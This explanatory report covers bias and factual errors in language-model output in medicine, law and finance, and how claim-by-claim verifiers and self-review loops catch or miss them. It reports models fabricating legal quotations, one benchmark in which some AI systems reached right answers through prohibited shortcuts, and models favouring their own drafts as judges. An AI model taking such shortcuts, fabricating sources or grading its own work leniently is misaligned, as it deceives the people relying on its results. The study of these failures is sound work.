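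Open-ended advice may be more prone to bias than yes-or-no decisions. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) tested GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models on negotiating a job offer and found that gender still affected the advice. The researchers based their prompts on questions that professionals had put to an AI negotiation coach, and deliberately said little about the candidate. They recorded the target salary and which other terms of employment the advice mentioned. Stereotypes have more room to influence an answer when the model has only a first name and a vague question, and must fill in the rest, than when it has a full credit file and must answer yes or no. Many real requests for financial or legal advice are closer to the vague question.

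### Dialect and accent

A person's way of writing can also suggest their race. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared tweets in African American English ("I be so happy") with versions in standard American English ("I am so happy"). The researchers tested 12 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, without mentioning the writer's race.

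In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on a tweet the defendant had written. They convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In another, the models had to sentence a defendant who had committed murder to either death or life imprisonment. They chose death 27.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English. The tweets were not evidence of a crime and courts do not decide cases this way, so these figures measure prejudice in the models, not wrongful convictions.

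Hofmann and colleagues got much more positive answers when they asked the models about African Americans directly than when they used text in African American English. GPT-4 described African Americans with words such as "intelligent" and "ambitious", but it associated the dialect with "suspicious" and "aggressive". Training on human feedback had improved what models said openly about race but had no clear effect on how they responded to dialect. A model could therefore pass a test that states a person's race, or even one that signals it with a name, and still fail a test that uses dialect.

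These models are now old, but Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, still found that models linked dialect to stereotypes. They trained models further on paired examples to make them treat the two dialects alike. This reduced the bias for some traits when a model was given one tweet at a time, but the improvement didn't consistently hold when it compared two. A law firm could run into the same problem if it asked a model which of two witnesses sounded more credible.

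Accents can also lead to bias in ambient scribes, because a program that mishears some patients more often will write worse notes about them. The Auditor General of Ontario names accents as a possible source of bias but doesn't measure how much they affect the notes. When the province chose its scribes, it asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but didn't require any test results. The answer counted for 10 of the 530 points, with no minimum score, and the approved vendors averaged 6. The province already sent every vendor the same two recordings, so it could have had people with different accents read the same scripts and compared the number of errors in each version.

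### When a difference is proper

Good medical advice sometimes differs between groups. A doctor should consider pregnancy when a 30-year-old woman has abdominal pain, and a model that gave her the same advice as a man of her age would be dangerous. Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, such as a past mastectomy, because swapping the sex would have changed the meaning of the case. His test therefore can't show how models handle these patients, for whom sex may matter most.

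The same objection applies to race. Some diseases are more common in some groups, so a model that ignored this could be less accurate. But models can exaggerate real differences. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had two models write 36,000 imaginary patient cases covering 18 conditions, and compared the patients with American health statistics. For the typical condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high with OpenAI's o3-mini and 31 points too high with DeepSeek-R1. An earlier study put the figure for GPT-4 at 15 points. The models were inventing typical patients, not treating real ones, so this doesn't measure bias in care. But a medical school that taught from such cases would give its students a distorted picture of who gets these conditions.

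A test needs a medical standard, as well as a pair of outputs, to show whether a difference between them is justified. Omar and colleagues compared the models' recommendations with those of physicians and concluded that clinical reasoning and guidelines did not justify the size of the gaps. Higher rates of depression in a group might justify asking its members about their mental health somewhat more often, but asking six times as often as clinically needed is much harder to defend.

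Race has no such legitimate role in setting a mortgage rate. Bowen and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often Black and white borrowers with similar credit fell behind on their payments, so the higher rates would not have protected a lender from risk.

### Checks that could find bias

Paired testing before release has the best evidence behind it. Rickman's test found a difference between two models that a council might otherwise have thought interchangeable, and his code is free to use. A council that saw his results could choose Llama 3 for this task. Young and Matthews recommend using several names for each group, measuring the noise and testing every configuration that a hospital will use, because changing the settings can change the answers. Vohra and Ravikiran also tested their method by planting artificial gaps of known size in their data, and it reliably detected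 the larger ones. Without a step like this, a null result may only mean that the test was too weak.

An omission check, which starts from the record, could flag that the 84-year-old woman's summary left out her poor mobility and lack of a care package. It would probably not flag the missing word "complex", which is a matter of emphasis. AI checkers are also poor at noticing missing facts, as the experiments with altered medical notes showed. Because models leave things out of everyone's summaries, flagged omissions don't reveal bias unless someone counts them by sex or race.

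A hospital or lender can also monitor outcomes for different groups after it starts using a model. This includes the decisions of the people who read the model's text, which a test before release does not. But groups can differ in need or risk, so a raw gap in outcomes is weak evidence of bias. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that observable risk factors, such as credit scores, explain most of the racial gap in loan refusals by human lenders. A gap of one or two percentage points remained, and unobserved risk explained at least some of it.

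In social care, adjusting for recorded need could hide the bias that the adjustment is meant to isolate. Suppose a council finds that women receive fewer home visits than men, and then adjusts for the level of need in their files. If a model has described the women as "independent" and the men as "unable", the women will appear to need less, and the gap will disappear. The council would have to measure need from something the model didn't write, such as the social workers' original notes or a new in-person assessment.

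## Checking each claim against a source

Comparing two versions of a summary can reveal bias, but finding a false statement requires comparing the text with a source. Software can do much of this checking, one atomic claim at a time.

### One note, step by step

Suppose an ambient scribe drafts this note after a consultation:

"Ms Reed has had a cough for three weeks and has never smoked. Her chest X-ray was clear. She will take amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day and should stop it if she develops a rash."

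The software has a transcript of the visit and Ms Reed's medical record. A model first splits the note into claims. Each claim has to make sense alone, so the model replaces "she" with "Ms Reed" and "it" with "amoxicillin". The software then searches the transcript and the record for the passages closest to each claim. It usually looks for similar meanings as well as identical words, so a search about smoking can find a remark about cigarettes. The verifier then compares each claim with its passages and chooses a verdict.

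| Claim | Closest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ms Reed has had a cough for three weeks. | Transcript: "about three weeks now" | Supported |
| Ms Reed has never smoked. | Nothing about smoking | Unverifiable |
| Ms Reed's chest X-ray was clear. | Radiologist's report: a shadow on the right lung | Refuted |
| Ms Reed will take amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day. | Transcript: same drug, dose and frequency | Supported |
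| Ms Reed should stop amoxicillin if she develops a rash. | Transcript: "any rash, stop taking them" | Supported |

A useful report puts the evidence next to the claim, so the doctor can correct the X-ray line without searching the record. The smoking line may be true, so the doctor may only need to ask about it rather than correct it.

A verifier can go wrong here by using its general knowledge, since many patients have never smoked and the claim sounds plausible. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) includes instructions to label a claim "not addressed" if the reference text doesn't mention it, however likely it seems. Under these instructions, certainty is also part of the claim, so if a radiologist wrote "possible pneumonia" and the note has "pneumonia", the verifier must label the claim as contradicted.

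### What splitting can lose

A model splitting the last sentence of Ms Reed's note into claims could easily drop the condition and produce "Ms Reed should stop amoxicillin", which is the opposite of the plan. The verifier might then report an error that the note doesn't contain, or it might match the claim to the words "stop taking them" and pass it.

A real example comes from VeriFact, a Stanford system that checks text against a patient's record. One summary listed four kinds of test, ending with an ultrasound of the heart, and then three conditions that the tests had not found. The model that split the summary into claims paired the last test with the last condition, producing the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no sign of orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, call this claim nonsensical because a heart ultrasound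 does not examine the eye socket.

Checking whole sentences avoids this problem but creates another. The first sentence of Ms Reed's note is half supported and half unverifiable, so no single verdict fits it. Doctors also write in fragments, orders and questions, which are neither true nor false. When Chung and colleagues cut doctors' own summaries into sentences, 19.8% of the pieces were not checkable statements, compared with 0.4% when a model rewrote the same summaries as atomic claims.

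Models differ in how well they split text into claims. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, found that Gemini extracted relevant and correct facts from clinical notes, while Llama 3 extracted fewer facts and did so inconsistently. If the model drops a claim at this stage, the verifier cannot check it.

### VeriFact and the patient's record

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Each patient had two summaries, one written by a doctor and one by a model from the notes of the stay. The researchers split the summaries into 13,290 statements, some of them atomic claims and some whole sentences. Three clinicians judged each statement against the patient's record, and other physicians settled disagreements. This review took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours.

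The table shows the results for the summaries that the model wrote.

| Agreement | Atomic claims | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Between clinicians | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| Between VeriFact and the clinicians' consensus | 88.8% | 92.7% |

VeriFact seems to be about as good as one clinician. The paper's abstract suggests that it outperforms the average clinician, with 92.7% against 88.5%, but the first figure is for sentences and the second is for claims. On claims alone, the two are almost equal. The comparison also favours VeriFact because a consensus contains fewer mistakes than one clinician's judgement and is therefore easier to agree with. Both VeriFact figures also come from the best of the many settings that the researchers tried.

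Overall agreement can also hide poor detection of errors. Most statements in the AI-written summaries were true, so a checker that passed everything would have agreed with the clinicians most of the time. When at least one of the three clinicians marked a statement as unsupported, all three agreed only about a third of the time. Some drop in agreement is inevitable here, because this group excludes every statement that all three accepted. But the low agreement also means that the correct label is least certain for the statements that matter most.

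VeriFact can still find errors that a busy reader would probably miss. One AI-written summary for a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct stated that doctors had put in a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse. He did have septic shock and a breathing tube, but the nurses' notes showed the tube was for a procedure. VeriFact flagged the false reason and passed 27 of the summary's 30 claims.

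The number of retrieved passages had the largest effect on VeriFact's performance. Agreement rose as the researchers increased the number from 5 to 50, the most their hardware could handle, and it was still rising at 50. Searching the patient's whole record also worked better than searching only the current stay. VeriFact used Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024, so a newer model with room for more text would probably do better.

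VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, who knew things that were not in the available notes. It agreed with the clinicians on 79.2% of claims even when it only had to decide whether the record supported each one. Chung and colleagues expect a similar decline if a doctor edits an AI draft and adds information from the bedside. A hospital would therefore get more from the check by running it before the doctor edits.

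### Finding medical errors without a record

Comparing a text with the record won't catch a wrong diagnosis that is already in the record. A checker with medical knowledge might still notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit the symptoms. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, or standard test, for this skill. Each of its 3,848 clinical texts is either correct or has one planted error in the diagnosis, treatment, drug, next step in care or organism behind an infection.

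Most of the texts are rewritten exam questions. In one, a 23-year-old man collapses while pitching in a baseball game. The planted error is a diagnosis of aortic stenosis, but the examination points to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Another 488 texts are real notes from hospitals in the University of Washington system. Medical students added errors to half of these notes, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

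About half of the 925 test notes contain an error, so a checker that always answered "error" would be right 51% of the time. Two doctors, who marked 569 of the notes, were right about 79.6% and 71.6% of them. The best model in the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 70.2%.

A model can have high recall but poor precision. OpenAI's o1-preview found 452 of the 475 notes with errors (95% recall). But its overall accuracy was only 67.5%, which implies that it also flagged about 278 of the 450 correct notes, so its precision was about 62%. A doctor would soon learn to ignore a checker that flagged most correct notes.

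Later work raised the scores mainly by changing how researchers used the models. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, gave GPT-5 the original instructions and got 66.9%. They then had a model analyze the mistakes on practice notes and rewrite the instructions, which raised GPT-5's score to 78.5%. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuards*, reached 77.0% by having two copies of a model check each note and a third decide when the two differed.

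These scores are close to the better doctor's, but the gap is wider on real hospital notes, where GPT-5 with the improved instructions scored 72.9% and the doctors scored 76.0% and 77.2%. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well have closed the gap. According to *MedErrBench* (2026), MEDEC also covers only one language and few kinds of error.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than the ones models make by themselves. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector and tested it on general question-answering. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.6% on hallucinations that a model had produced on request, but only 66% to 69% on collections of natural ones. The size of the drop may differ for medical notes, but a hospital should be cautious about any score that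 comes only from planted errors.

### Three levels of checking in law

A legal citation needs up to three checks: whether the case exists, whether it contains the quotation, and whether it supports the lawyer's point.

To check that a cited case exists, software has to compare the case's name as well as the volume and page, because an invented case may have the same citation as a real one. Lexis and Westlaw have occasionally linked invented cases to real ones for this reason, according to UNC Law Library.

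For the second, software only has to match the text, allowing for ellipses where the lawyer shortened the passage and square brackets where the lawyer changed a word.

The third check requires reading the decision, because a quotation may come from a dissenting judge or from a description of an argument that the court rejected. A model can compare the lawyer's point with the decision, but whether the decision supports the point is a legal judgement, so a lawyer should confirm the model's answer.

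In United States v. Farris, all the cases cited in the brief existed, but some quotations were invented and the brief misstated what courts had decided. The first check is therefore not enough, because software that only looked up the citations would have found no errors.

Even the first check depends on a database free of fake cases. When Judge Castel sanctioned the lawyers in Mata v. Avianca, he attached the invented Varghese decision to his order as an example. Lexis and Westlaw imported its full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They replaced the text with an image within days, but until then a lawyer who searched for a passage from Varghese could have found it in a respected database.

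Both companies now put a warning at the top of decisions that discuss suspect citations. On 5 June 2026, the warning appeared on 889 decisions in Lexis and 797 in Westlaw. Lexis also plans to show whether the suspected problem is with the citation, the case name, the quotation or the holding.

*Hallucination Free?*, a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited by UNC Law Library, found error rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools that use retrieval, which were supposed to make such errors rare. A version of the article was already circulating in 2024, so these figures are for old software and can't be used to estimate how often today's products fail.

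Several companies and researchers, including GPTZero and Charlotin, offer automatic citation checkers. These tools have found false citations, but those findings don't show how many errors the tools miss. Independent tests are hard to find. A law firm could run a small test by adding invented cases, altered quotations and misused precedents to an old brief and counting how many of each the checker flags. The misused precedents would be the most informative, since the other two are easier to catch.

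### Recalculating financial figures

Some financial claims have no matching sentence in any source. A company's accounts may give its revenue and costs but not its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold. The software then has to calculate the margin to check the claim.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, describe a system that sorts claims into six types and checks each type differently.

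| Type | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | "Total revenue was $42.3 billion" | Match the value to a cell in the accounts |
| Temporal | "Revenue declined in Q3 2024" | Compare the period with the source |
| Entity-attribute | "The CFO is Jane Smith" | Match the person to the role |
| Comparative | "Revenue grew 15% year-over-year" | Recalculate the change |
| Regulatory | "Per SEC Rule 10b-5 requirements" | Look up the rule |
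| Computational | "Gross margin was 62.4%" | Rebuild the formula and recalculate |

For a computational claim, FinGround first picks the formula from a library of 47. It then finds the inputs in the company's tables, does the sum and accepts a difference of up to 0.5% for rounding. Suppose the accounts show revenue of $1,000 million and a cost of sales of $419 million:

gross margin = (1,000 − 419) ÷ 1,000 = 58.1%

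The claim of 62.4% is therefore false, although neither percentage appears in the accounts. Guo and colleagues report that general-purpose verifiers fail on ratios and margins even when given the right passage, because the problem is in the reasoning, not the search. Computational claims also had the highest error rate in their test data, at 28.4%.

The test data contained 1,200 answers by two OpenAI models, and three financial experts had marked the claims. FinGround's detector had a recall of 90.2% and a precision of 92.7%, but recall fell to 71.4% when a false figure was within 5% of the true one. If revenue was $39 billion, a report that gave it as $40 billion would be harder to catch than one that gave $60 billion, probably for a human reader too. Words such as "approximately" caused about half of the false alarms.

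A checking system can outperform others simply because it has a better search engine. To rule this out, Guo and colleagues gave FinGround's retrieval to three competing systems and compared all four on questions about company earnings. The best competitor, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, hallucinated 11.3% of its claims, and the worst hallucinated 14.9%. FinGround's rate was 3.6% after it rewrote the claims it had flagged, which is 68% lower than the best competitor's.

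FinGround made fewer unsupported claims but did not answer more questions correctly. It got 75.1% right, compared with 75.8% for GPT-4o with the same retrieval. An analyst might still prefer FinGround, because a missing figure is usually less dangerous than a false one.

Guo and colleagues, who work at the University of Hong Kong and the company Stellaris AI, tested their own system. They used OpenAI models to produce the test answers and to train the detector, which scored three to four points lower on text from two other developers' models. A test by an outside group on reports by current models would be more convincing.

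### Rules for numbers, models for sentences

Exact rules are better than a model's judgement for checking details that either match the source or don't, such as serial numbers. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that drafts reports on damaged medical devices and combines both methods to check them. The reports go to insurers, courts and public authorities, so a wrong date or device number could affect who pays for the damage.

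Before the model writes anything, logical rules check that the expert has supplied enough information. One rule requires either a device's type, category and serial number, or its category, the party involved and a description of the damage. If neither set is complete, the system doesn't generate the text.

After the model writes a section, pattern-matching rules compare the section's dates, numbers and identifiers with the expert's input. They treat "2024-11-03" and "03.11.2024" as the same date. For ordinary statements, the software measures how similar each one is to the source in wording and meaning. It also compares the source against the report to find material that the report lacks.

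| What the system checked | False content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Statements | 72% | 65% |

Statements are harder to check because a false one can closely resemble a true one. "The pump failed before the fall" and "the pump failed after the fall" differ by one word. Even for structured values, the rules missed about one false item in six. Sigloch and Benzmüller note that the results depend on how many of the field's formats and terms the rules cover.

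The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the rates may be lower for errors that occur naturally. They also tested the system's usefulness with only one expert, who wrote three reports with it and three without. With the system, the expert spent half as long writing but twice as long on the final review, and total working time fell by 30%.

### When there is no claim or no reliable source

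Suppose Ms Reed also told the doctor that she had coughed up blood, and the note left this out. All five claims in the table would get the same verdicts, because the note makes no claim about the blood to check. Yet this omission could matter more than the false line about the X-ray. VeriFact also misses omissions like this, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge.

The damage reports show that checking in both directions helps, but their source was information that an expert had entered for the report, and almost all of it belonged in the text. Most of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in the note, so the same check would probably raise many more false alarms there.

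The source may also be wrong, and Guo and colleagues stress that "supported" means only that a claim agrees with its source. Chung and colleagues warn that doctors copy outdated information from one note to the next, and that an error can remain in old notes after someone corrects it in a new one. VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, so it could use the old error to support a false claim or reject a correct one. Companies also revise published figures. FinGround sensibly uses the most recent filing and flags the conflict.

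For public information, software can at least rank its sources. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches trusted collections first, such as medical or legal databases, and turns to the open web only if they don't contain an answer. If neither search provides enough support, the system declines to answer. However, it skips both searches when the model rates its own first answer as reliable enough, although models are often confidently wrong. It also tends to accept false premises in a question, such as the £25,000 ISA allowance.

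Finally, some claims are judgements that no single passage can prove. "Ms Reed's cough is probably due to an infection" depends on the X-ray, how long she has been ill, her other symptoms and what the doctor has ruled out. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on such questions, using 750 cases from real hospital records. A system might have to decide whether staff had followed a treatment protocol. It could answer yes or no, or report that the record lacked the necessary data or that the evidence was medically ambiguous.

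The systems chose the right answer in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. For every system, answering yes or no when it should have deferred was a more common error than deferring when a clear answer existed. Some right answers came from investigations that broke the rules, for example by taking a prohibited shortcut. Scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points when Chatrath and colleagues excluded these answers. The reference answers came mostly from a panel of models, which the researchers calibrated against clinicians' reviews of a sample. Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore be disputable.

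When "don't know" means that data are missing, a nurse can look for the lost test result. More searching won't help when the evidence is ambiguous, so a doctor has to decide.

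## Loops in which a model reviews and rewrites a draft

In a proofreading loop, when a verifier refutes a claim, a model corrects the sentence and the verifier checks the new version. A rewrite can remove an error, but it can also spoil a correct sentence, so some loops make a draft worse.

### The algorithm

A typical loop runs like this:

1. A model writes a draft.
2. A model splits the draft into atomic claims.
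3. The system gathers evidence for each claim, if it has any, and the verifier accepts or flags the claim.
4. If the verifier flags nothing, the loop stops and the system releases the draft.
5. If the loop has reached its limit, say three rewrites, it stops anyway. The system releases the draft with flags still open or sends it to a person.
6. Otherwise a model rewrites the flagged claims, with the verifier's reasons in its prompt, and the loop returns to step 2.

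Suppose Ms Reed's note goes through this loop. The verifier flags the claim that her chest X-ray was clear, a model rewrites it to say that the X-ray showed a shadow on the right lung, and the verifier accepts the new version. If the loop rewrites only refuted claims, the unsupported claim that she has never smoked stays in the note, because nothing in her record contradicts it.

The stopping rule in step 4 depends only on the verifier's objections, so the loop can end with a wrong draft. If the model had changed the line to "Ms Reed had a chest X-ray", the verifier would have accepted that too, and the note would no longer have mentioned the shadow.

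In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that repeatedly checked their own answers flagged a growing share of the wrong ones from round to round, but they also got worse at recognising the right ones. This is partly to be expected, because answers that a model accepts leave the loop early and the doubtful ones remain. Overall, the loop still corrected more answers than it made wrong.

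### What the checker has to go on

A model that reviews its own draft has only the draft, its instructions and what it learned in training. It can detect conflicting dates or a wrong total, but it can't establish that a court case exists. This is why the lawyer in Mata v. Avianca could not verify a case that ChatGPT had invented by asking ChatGPT about it.

A second model may have learned different things and so make different mistakes. But without documents it also judges from memory.

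Outside evidence makes the task easier because the verifier can compare two texts instead of relying on recall. Correcting the X-ray line requires the radiologist's report, however capable the model is, and even a small model can do it with the report.

### Early hopes and a setback

In 2023, researchers tried to get better answers by having models criticise their own work. In chain-of-verification, a method by Dhuliawala and colleagues, a model writes questions that test the facts in its draft, answers them and revises the draft. In Self-Refine, a model alternates between criticising its draft and revising it. Both methods improved answers in some tests.

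Later that year Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that Huang's team found models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks when nobody told them whether they were right. Critics also pointed out that some of the earlier gains depended on access to the correct answers. With that access, a system can revise only its wrong answers, but a hospital or law firm has no list of correct answers to give it.

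### When rereading helps

Newer results are more mixed than Huang's title suggests. Stav and colleagues had five models reconsider their answers without outside help. The models improved most on a logic puzzle that requires finding true-or-false values to satisfy a list of conditions. Solutions to this puzzle are hard to find but easy to check. A second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average and turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases, compared with up to 13.25% on harder tests of reasoning and knowledge.

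On one set of multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's second pass changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, slightly lowering its accuracy. In a word game, the same model changed its first idea in about 99% of turns and scored worse. It was probably not checking whether each idea needed changing, since it changed nearly all of them.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran a similar test on 29 models with freely downloadable weights. A second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Results were worst on yes-or-no questions about a short text, where 20 of 28 models lost accuracy. More forceful instructions to change the answer added more new errors than corrections.

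Some failures happen because a model doesn't use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The main test covered 14 models without the extra training that teaches "reasoning" models to work through a problem before answering. On average, they were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the mistake appeared as their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this gap. Tsui attributes the gap to training examples, which rarely show a writer stopping to correct an error.

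Most loops paste the draft into a new prompt, which should avoid part of this blind spot, but the benefit may be small in practice. When Tsui presented models' own unprompted errors to them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors.

None of these tests involved long documents, where a model has more content to damage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, asked five research agents, which search the web and write reports, to revise their own reports. The agents made over 90% of the changes that a simulated user requested, but they also dropped or weakened 16% to 28% of the earlier version's content, including material the user hadn't mentioned. When the only instruction was to reflect on the report and revise it, the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell for all four agents that gave citations. A consultancy that asks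 a model to polish a report once more before publication takes the same risk. The agents date from 2025, but better instructions and a separate reviser did not readily solve the problem.

### Why two models miss the same error

Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can make the same mistakes, such as giving the outdated £85,000 limit on British deposit protection.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were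 wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Adding more checkers therefore helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what a verifier does. The number of independent votes in such a panel is roughly:

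independent votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. The 100 people whose majority vote set the right answer also disagreed on some of these items, so a few of the models' "errors" are debatable.

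For a loop, the damaging case is a false claim that both the writer and the verifier accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for its frequency. If one model accepts a share a of false claims, the other accepts a share b, and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

share that both accept = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

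Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, 0.5% of false claims would pass both models. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% would pass both, or five times as many.

Evidence conflicts on whether it helps to use a verifier from another developer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that checking by a different model family helped most and self-checking least. Strong models were especially likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity and found that pairing different families lowered the correlation between those judgements from 0.36 to 0.26 by one method and from 0.42 to 0.35 by another. But the share of false claims that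 both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% by the first method, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by the second.

The two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues had models check worked solutions, including their own, while Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of different models judge ready-made statements. A verifier from a different family is probably a sensible choice if it is no less accurate. But the formula shows that a less accurate verifier from a different family can easily be worse than an accurate one from the same family.

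### Whether models favour their own text

A model may also judge its own writing too kindly. This is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) controlled for quality by comparing answers that two other models had scored nearly equally. Some of the 20 models favoured their own answers, others marked them down, and more capable models weren't reliably less biased. Asking the models to judge qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately, instead of giving one overall verdict, cut the bias by 31.5% on average.

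Part of the effect may come from what the judge is told about who wrote the draft. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models scored sets of story requirements, which carry no writing style. Without labels, the models did not favour the sets they had chosen themselves. They scored a set higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. A loop's designer can easily avoid this by leaving the author out of the verifier's prompt.

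### Noland v. Land of the Free

In *Noland v. Land* (2025), a leasing agent's appeal in a dispute over her pay, her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, told the California Court of Appeal that he wrote first drafts of the briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and then ran them through other AI tools to find errors. He did not read the result before filing it. The court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, and that the reply brief contained many more fabricated quotations.

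Most of the cited cases exist. One quotation, about repeated motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), supposedly came from Schimmel v. Levin, but the real decision never mentions summary judgment. A simple text search of the decision would have shown that the quotation wasn't in it.

Mostafavi admitted relying on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. James Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, identifies the last three as the checkers and writes that the tools "amplified each other's fabrications" (*Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*). The judges did not say this. Their account shows that the checks failed to stop the false quotations, but nobody has established whether the checkers added any, what Mostafavi asked them or whether they could search a legal database. It is also unclear how many of the false quotations were in his own drafts. If there were none,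 the step meant to improve the briefs introduced all of them.

The court fined Mostafavi $10,000. It still considered Noland's arguments and found them without merit, so the false quotations probably weren't why she lost the appeal. It refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers had not pointed out the fabrications and seemed to learn of them only from the court.

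### A loop for questions about heart disease

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) is the most detailed audit of a review-and-rewrite loop in medicine. It used 160 questions about four sets of European guidelines on heart disease. Of these, 100 described a patient and were based on published cases, and 60 asked about facts such as the threshold for an operation.

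OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences, with instructions not to hedge. The much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims and checked each general medical claim against five passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, up to three times. The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times on every question, for a total of 1,920 runs.

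The verifier refuted 606 claims in first drafts. Masimov and colleagues checked each one by hand and had a practising doctor confirm those they judged to be real errors. Most studies would have counted all 606 as hallucinations.

| What the audit found | Flagged claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| The claim was right according to another source | 50 | 8% |
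| The claim followed another version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Precision ranged from 44.7% to 50.6%, depending on the search method, and was highest when the search covered only the relevant guideline and section. An outdated recommendation can also mislead a doctor, but counting the 37 outdated recommendations as real errors raises overall precision only to 53%.

Many of the 284 hallucinations were the same error repeated in different runs, and grouping them left 59 distinct errors. About two-thirds of these were a wrong number or a recommendation that was too strong or too weak, and six falsely attributed something to the guideline. A single run flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 errors, and three runs together flagged 71% to 80%.

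True recall could be lower or higher than these figures. It could be lower because the 59 errors include only those that at least one run flagged, so any error that the verifier always accepted is missing. It could be higher because each run appears to have started with a freshly written answer, so an error that one run didn't flag may not have been in that run's draft. For the same reason, checking one draft three times might not catch 71% to 80% of its errors.

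Rewriting completely fixed 38 of the 59 distinct errors. But the verifier also refuted 75 distinct claims that were correct, and 15 of these ended up as errors. The final answers still contained 76 flagged claims, of which 27 were false alarms and 49 were errors. The loop had failed to fix 26 of those 49 errors, and the correction step had introduced another 17.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 repeat the verifier's work with the same passages. Although it is a stronger model, it refuted nearly half of the claims that GPT-4.1-mini had wrongly refuted (113 of 235). Both models come from OpenAI and saw the same evidence, and either fact could explain the shared mistakes. Disagreement between the models still helped identify errors. The doctor reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had accepted, without seeing the models' verdicts, and found errors in 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed and 2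 of the other 89.

### What "1.7% of answers" leaves out

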